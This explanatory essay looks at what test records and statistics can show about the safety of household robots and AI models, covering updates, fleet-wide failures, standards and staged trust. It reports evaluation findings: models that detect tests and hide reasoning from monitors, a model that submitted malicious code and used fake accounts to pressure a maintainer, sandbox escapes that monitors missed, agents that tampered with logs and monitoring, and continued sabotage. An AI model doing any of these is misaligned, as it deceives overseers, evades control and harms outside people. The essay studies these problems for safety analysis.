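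Somebody also has to choose how much risk is acceptable. A limit of one serious injury in ten million hours of use might satisfy a family. If ten million robots ran continuously, that limit would allow about one injury every hour, or 8,760 a year. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends that society set such limits through collective deliberation. Limits on single robots would still not cover harm that appears only when the effects of many robots are combined, such as the spread of resistant bacteria.

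Finally, the proof has to apply to the actual robot in the flat. Ammann lists this among the programme's open problems: a person who receives a proof needs good reason to believe that it applies to this particular system. A repaired gripper or a software update could make the robot differ from its description in the proof, and so could anything a volitional robot has learned or decided since the engineer examined it. People can check whether the robot still matches that description only by inspecting and testing it.

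## How much can testing and experience show?

Testing avoids some of the problems with proofs, because nobody has to describe the whole flat or define harm for every case in advance. Testers run the robots, count the injuries and estimate how often more will happen. People trust lifts and aircraft largely because of such records, and a robot's record would count as evidence whatever anyone believed about its will.

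### From a clean record to a number

Suppose a company's household robots have worked for a total of *n* hours without killing anyone. If deaths happen independently, at a constant average rate of *λ* per hour, the chance of such a clean record is

e^(−*λn*)

The probability of seeing no deaths in *n* hours falls to 5% when *λn* is about 3, where *λ* is the true death rate per hour. If the true rate were above 3/*n*, a record with no deaths would occur less than 5% of the time, so statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound on the rate. To show with 95% confidence that the robots cause fewer than one death per 100 million hours, the company needs 300 million hours without a death.

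| What the company wants to show | Clean robot-hours needed | Time for 10,000 robots running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Under one serious injury per 10 million hours | 30 million | 4 months |
| Under one death per 100 million hours | 300 million | 3.4 years |
| Fewer killings than people commit (one per 170 million hours) | 510 million | 5.8 years |

If one person dies during testing, the figure in the middle row rises to about 474 million hours, or 5.4 years, even if the death was bad luck.

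The bound doesn't mean that the robots are 95% likely to be safe, because any such probability also depends on how likely each possible rate seemed beforehand. Someone who had thought all rates equally likely would be 95% sure that the true one is below 3/*n*, yet should give the robots only an even chance of completing the next *n* hours without a death. Someone with good grounds for expecting harmless robots could be more confident, but those grounds would have to come from the arguments about will, reason, evolution and values, none of which has provided strong ones.

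Engineers can learn faster by counting near misses, such as hard knocks that injure nobody. To estimate the risk of death from that count, they need to know how many near misses to expect for each death. That ratio may be fairly steady for harm caused by clumsiness, but a robot that harms someone on purpose may do so without any earlier near misses.

### What the number takes for granted

The calculation assumes that the robots will go on behaving as they did during the count, that the conditions were like those in people's homes, and that one failure doesn't make another more likely. These assumptions are roughly true of lifts, but all three are harder to justify for a robot with a will of its own.

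| Assumption | A will of its own | Learning | Software updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour stays the same | The robot takes up gardening after the count ends | It discovers that hiding breakages keeps the family happy | A new version replaces the one that earned the record |
| Conditions are representative | It seeks out places nobody tested, such as a sunny roof | It adapts to one family's habits, which no test flat had | Engineers try the update for days and families use it for months |
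| Failures are independent | Robots that all want water for plants take it in the same drought | Robots that share lessons share mistakes | A faulty update reaches every flat overnight |

On a strict reading, the count of safe hours restarts with each update. If the company updates its 10,000 robots every month, each version logs about 7.3 million hours, which can show at best that it causes fewer than one death per 2.4 million hours. That is about 40 times weaker than the target. A full restart is too strict for an update that corrects a spelling mistake, but changes to a language model can matter a great deal. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested whether models would continue sabotage already under way. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did so 3% of the time, its successor Opus 4.7 never did, and the company's more capable Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time. Anthropic's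 *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that such tendencies may change suddenly as models grow.

It also matters what the robots do during those hours. If they spend 99% of their time charging or cleaning empty rooms, 300 million hours without a death include only 3 million within reach of a person. For a nursing robot that is always within reach of a patient, those 3 million hours support a bound of one death per million hours, which is a hundred times weaker than the bound from all 300 million.

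### Models that notice the test

A language model, unlike a lift under inspection, may recognise that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. The model may then behave well because it is being tested, so good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

AISI tests some models before their developers release them. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reported on 3 December that in one of these tests Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its thoughts. OpenAI found that its agents wrote down much less of their reasoning once told that a monitor was watching.

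Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 trials. Taken at face value, this result puts its failure rate below about 0.3%. But if the model suspected a test in 96% of the trials, and always behaves well when it suspects one, only the other 40 are evidence of its ordinary behaviour, and the bound rises to about 7%. This is the worst case, because a model that suspects a test may still behave as it would have anyway.

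Anthropic has tried to distinguish a model's suspicion that it is being tested from its acting on that suspicion. Its investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a second model scored how far any belief in being tested had shaped an actual choice. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 43% of Mythos 5.2's test records reached the threshold on this score, against 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. However, cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness had changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell how far to discount the results.

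Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2, released in November, showed a lower tendency to escape from sandboxes in controlled tests, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*. The improvement may reflect better training, or the model may have become better at recognizing when it is being observed. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which of the two explains why newer models behave better. The difference is important for a family with a robot, because the effects of better training would carry over to the home, while good behavior that depends on being observed might not.

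Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warned that a system able to deceive people and recognise tests could appear benign in evaluations and act differently afterwards. It wants outside testers to have access to a model's internals, which would let them suppress the internal signs of test awareness, rerun the same scenario and compare the results. That comparison would supply much of what cheema found missing.

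More realistic tests would help too, and AISI has built software that imitates ordinary use more closely. Realism is harder to achieve with robots. A company can fill a fake office with convincing emails, but it can't set fire to a flat with a real person inside. If it used a padded dummy instead, the robot would have a fairly good clue that it was being tested.

### When a model thinks real people are part of the test

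Test awareness can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026 AISI discovered that models in its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people. Their task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but AISI had left them with internet access. In the most serious case, according to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm followed.

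Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. A 95% interval for that rate runs from about 10% to 36%. The rate isn't an estimate for everyday use, because the task was to break into systems and AISI ran the model with its usual safeguards against hacking switched off.

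The model's reasoning is more informative than the rate. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people, so calling the behaviour an honest mistake would be too generous. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, and recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thought the situation was simulated.

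A household robot that had spent months in test flats with dummies could go wrong in the same way. It might conclude from the grandmother's stiff posture and slow reply that she was a dummy too.

Testers themselves are sometimes wrong about the test conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of outside organisations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, found three of the cases. A wider search of about 481 million records found all four and nothing else as serious.

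A measured safety rate depends heavily on the denominator. Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million, far lower than nine in 43, but in most of those 481 million records the model probably had no opportunity to break into anything real. The two figures also come from different models and tasks, so neither rate can be applied to a robot.

OpenAI disclosed similar incidents in 2026. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, OpenAI announced on 21 July that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. 凤凰网科技 adds that OpenAI's agents had tried to alter records of their activity and to weaken the monitoring of the company's internal work. In those cases the agents' reasoning stayed readable,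 and the outside evaluator METR found no evidence that they had successfully falsified it.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns software, apart from small experiments such as the one with the robot dog. People have also bypassed the safeguards on robots run by language models. With a body, such models can hurt people by mistake in more ways, and having one doesn't obviously make them more careful.

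### Failures that nobody notices

A record also counts only the failures people detect. Families notice deaths, but they may not notice a hidden breakage, or that a robot has taught their son to make only easy requests. If people notice half the failures of some kind, the true bound on their rate is twice the one calculated from the record.

Developers increasingly use one AI model to monitor another and block its actions before they do damage. In AISI's tests of this arrangement, researchers asked models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's real attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs.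 The monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated steps.

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors work are weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a long chain of reasoning. Physical harm is often hard to hide, so robots may be easier to monitor than software in that respect, although the planning that leads to harm may be easier to hide.

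### Ten thousand robots and one calendar

The table of robot-hours counts 10,000 robots working for a year as 10,000 separate years of experience. This is about right for gripper wear, since each gripper wears at its own pace, but it can be badly wrong for a flaw that all the robots' minds share.

In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Each of them might have run for years without trouble. That record was almost useless for predicting the effect of the update, because the update was new to all of the computers and reached them all within hours.

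The robots in the example accumulated their 300 million clean hours in only 3.4 calendar years. For failures that could affect every robot at once, such as those triggered by an update, a date or a message sent to all of them, the record therefore covers only 3.4 years. The same formula gives an upper bound of 3/3.4, or about 0.9 such failures a year. So a record that shows fewer than one death per 100 million hours is still compatible with a failure of the whole fleet about every fourteen months.

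Using more robots makes this worse. A fleet of 100,000 would complete the 300 million hours in about four months, and the upper bound on fleet-wide failures would rise to nearly nine a year. The company would gather the same evidence about individual accidents ten times faster, but only a tenth as much evidence about fleet-wide failures.

Danger to the species depends mostly on failures that many robots share. A single robot that goes wrong can kill a family, but it would take very many robots, failing or acting together, to threaten humanity. Confirming Kornai's benchmark of one extinction in 100 million years by this method would require 300 million years of observation, and an extinction would leave nobody to record it. Accident counts also miss slow harms. Ten million robots that fetch antibiotics for every cold could all have perfect records while adding to antibiotic resistance, because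 no inspector would record any one prescription as an accident.

Buying robots from several companies would help if their minds failed in different ways. Aircraft engineers use this approach when they have separately written programs check one another. But language models learn from much the same text by much the same methods, and Järviniemi and colleagues found the same bad reasoning in models from several developers.

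### What regulators ask for instead

Regulators ask the manufacturer of a machine to list the foreseeable hazards, estimate how likely and severe each is, reduce them, and tell the user about any remaining risk. They don't require a guarantee that the machine will never hurt anyone. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the main technical standards for robots, which companies follow voluntarily unless a law or contract requires compliance.

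The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, added limits on how hard a robot may press on someone working beside it, such as 140 newtons for a trapped hand. ISO 13482, from 2014, covers personal care robots, including mobile servant robots in the home, and its revision extends it to service robots more generally. Neither standard fits humanoids well, because the usual emergency measure is to cut the power, and a robot that must constantly balance to stay upright will then fall, perhaps onto the person who pressed the stop button. In 2025 ISO began work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need to balance actively.

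Some of these standards do contain probabilities. They commonly require a robot's safety circuits, such as the one that stops the arm, to have a dangerous failure less than once in a million hours. Engineers can justify that figure from the known failure rates of switches and relays. The family can use it to judge how likely the stop button is to work, but not how often they will need it.

European law has started to address machines that change after sale. The Machinery Regulation, which the EU adopted in 2023, applies from 20 January 2027. It uses the phrase "self-evolving behaviour" for machines that learn, and its main provisions on them are these:

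- The manufacturer must assess hazards that could arise as the machine develops in the intended way.
- The control system must not let the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- The machine must keep data on safety-related decisions made by its software for a year.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.
- An independent body must check machine-learning systems that perform safety functions.

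These rules are sensible for an autonomous robot. But a volitional robot could break the rule about defined tasks while remaining benign, as a cleaning robot would if it took up gardening. The regulation therefore offers no way to certify a robot with purposes of its own, and instead requires the manufacturer to prevent the robot from acting on them.

The rules have gaps too. A manufacturer can assess only the changes it foresees, and it is least likely to foresee a robot's new purposes. The independent check applies to learned systems that perform a safety function, so a robot with a conventional emergency stop might not need that check even if all its other behavior is learned. The regulation covers the assessment of products, so it does little to address how ten million approved robots would affect a society.

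### How people come to be trusted

People let strangers drive buses, perform surgery and look after children without a guarantee about any of them. A British driving test lasts about 40 minutes. By the formula for clean records, 40 minutes without a serious mistake shows only that the driver makes fewer than about 4.5 serious mistakes an hour, which would not justify a licence on its own. The test is enough only because people already know so much about human drivers in general.

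We mostly lack that background knowledge about robots, so a short test proves far less about them. But other features of a driver's licence would suit robots well. A licence covers particular vehicles, it can require a new test after a serious illness, and a court can take it away. A robot's permission could likewise cover cleaning but not nursing, lapse after a major update, and end after an incident. The licence is a poor model in one respect, because it lets only one person drive, whereas approval of a robot's software may put ten million copies to work.

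Liability also restrains people, because they have savings, jobs and freedom to lose. Suing a robot that owns nothing would achieve little, so injured people would have to sue the company behind it. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale. Liability gives manufacturers a reason to test carefully and to monitor their products after sale. It is weakest against the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it has and no one could sue after human extinction.

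Extending trust in stages is the practice that transfers best. A junior surgeon closes wounds under supervision before leading an operation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for something similar with AI models. Anthropic had added a 24-hour review before wider use of Mythos Preview inside the company, but the most worrying behaviour emerged only later, in monitored use. The institute therefore wants models controlled through gradual release, live monitoring, incident procedures and permission that has to be renewed.

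The company can use these statistics to decide how large each stage should be. Suppose the robots have run for 30 million hours without killing anyone. If the next stage adds 10 million hours, a third of the record so far, the company should expect one death in that stage at the upper bound of the death rate. If it goes straight to 300 million hours, it should expect 27 at the same rate. If it adds a third each time, it would reach 300 million hours in eight stages and could stop after any of them.

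AISI treated its own testing in roughly this way after the July incident. It paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and redesigned the tests before resuming most of them, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic likewise cited the incidents in cybersecurity tests when it raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1. Trust in stages should work this way, although "low" is not a probability that anyone could check.

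Giving a robot more power in stages exposes one that is clumsy or openly takes up harmful projects. It works much less well on a robot that behaves well because it is weak, or because it has worked out that good behaviour will bring it more freedom. Each stage gives the robot powers it didn't have before, so its record is limited evidence of how it will use them, just as a politician's conduct on a town council is limited evidence of how he would behave with an army.

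It therefore makes sense to give robots one power at a time, starting with those that people can take back. A family that lets its robot use the stove can lock the robot out of the kitchen if it burns something. A town that has given robots control of its electricity, water and police might need their cooperation to take that control back.
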